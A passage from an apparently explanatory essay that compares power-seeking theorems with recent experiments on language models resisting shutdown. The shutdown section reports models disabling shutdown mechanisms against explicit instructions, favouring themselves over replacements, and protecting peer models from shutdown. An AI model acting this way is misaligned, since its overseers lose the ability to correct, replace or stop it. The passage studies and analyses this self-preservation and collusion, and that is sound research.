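| 2 | 18% | 73% | 9% |
| 20 | 69% | 28% | 3% |

In the second row, people help the robot do things it couldn't do alone. The mathematics is the same in both rows, so we can't use it to determine which row is closer to reality. A theorem about retargetability could support the conjecture if taking control opened up more outcomes, but we would have to show this from facts about people, resources and the agent's abilities. Real options may also fit neither row, because Tarsney's results leave many kinds of control unranked.

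Turner and colleagues write that their results don't mathematically prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli write that theirs don't prove that people will build unaligned agents that seek power over the world. They also point out that people can want an agent to avoid shutdown, as with a map-making robot that should prevent its own deactivation.

### Shutdown experiments with language models

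In recent experiments, the wording of instructions has had a large effect on whether language models interfere with shutdown. Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave models tasks in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Some models interfered with the mechanism in up to 97 per cent of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to, but the rate varied with the model and with the strength, clarity and placement of the instruction. In a follow-up, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a model always complied when told explicitly that shutdown took priority over the task, even when it was also told that it would be wiped and replaced. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a team at Google DeepMind found that self-preserving sabotage fell to almost nothing when prompts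 didn't stress the importance of achieving a goal.

Other experiments changed the model's role or its training. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* asked the same model to judge a proposed replacement, once as the system in use and once as the candidate to replace it. The bias towards its own side was strongest when the candidate performed less than 2 per cent better. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, models also protected other models. Fortune reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model with which it had a positive history in 99.7 per cent of trials, although the prompts did not stress completing the task. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained models on answers that treated their continued operation as worth preserving, and then tested the models in 36 conversations of up to eight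 turns. Training on answers that gave the model a personal stake in continuing produced stronger self-preservation than training on answers that cited only practical losses.

These results neither confirm nor refute a theorem about orbits. A model that accepts shutdown doesn't refute it, because even if two thirds of the settings in an orbit favour staying on, that model may have one of the settings that favour shutdown. Nor does a model that resists shutdown confirm it, because the model could have learned resistance from its training examples or could be prioritising an unfinished task. A test of the theorem would have to permute the rewards used in training, as in the test suggested for Montezuma's Revenge. Rewording a prompt doesn't do this, because a clear instruction is not a permutation of an unclear one. The peer-preservation results are even less relevant to the theorems about survival,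 since a model can keep its own options open while another model shuts down.
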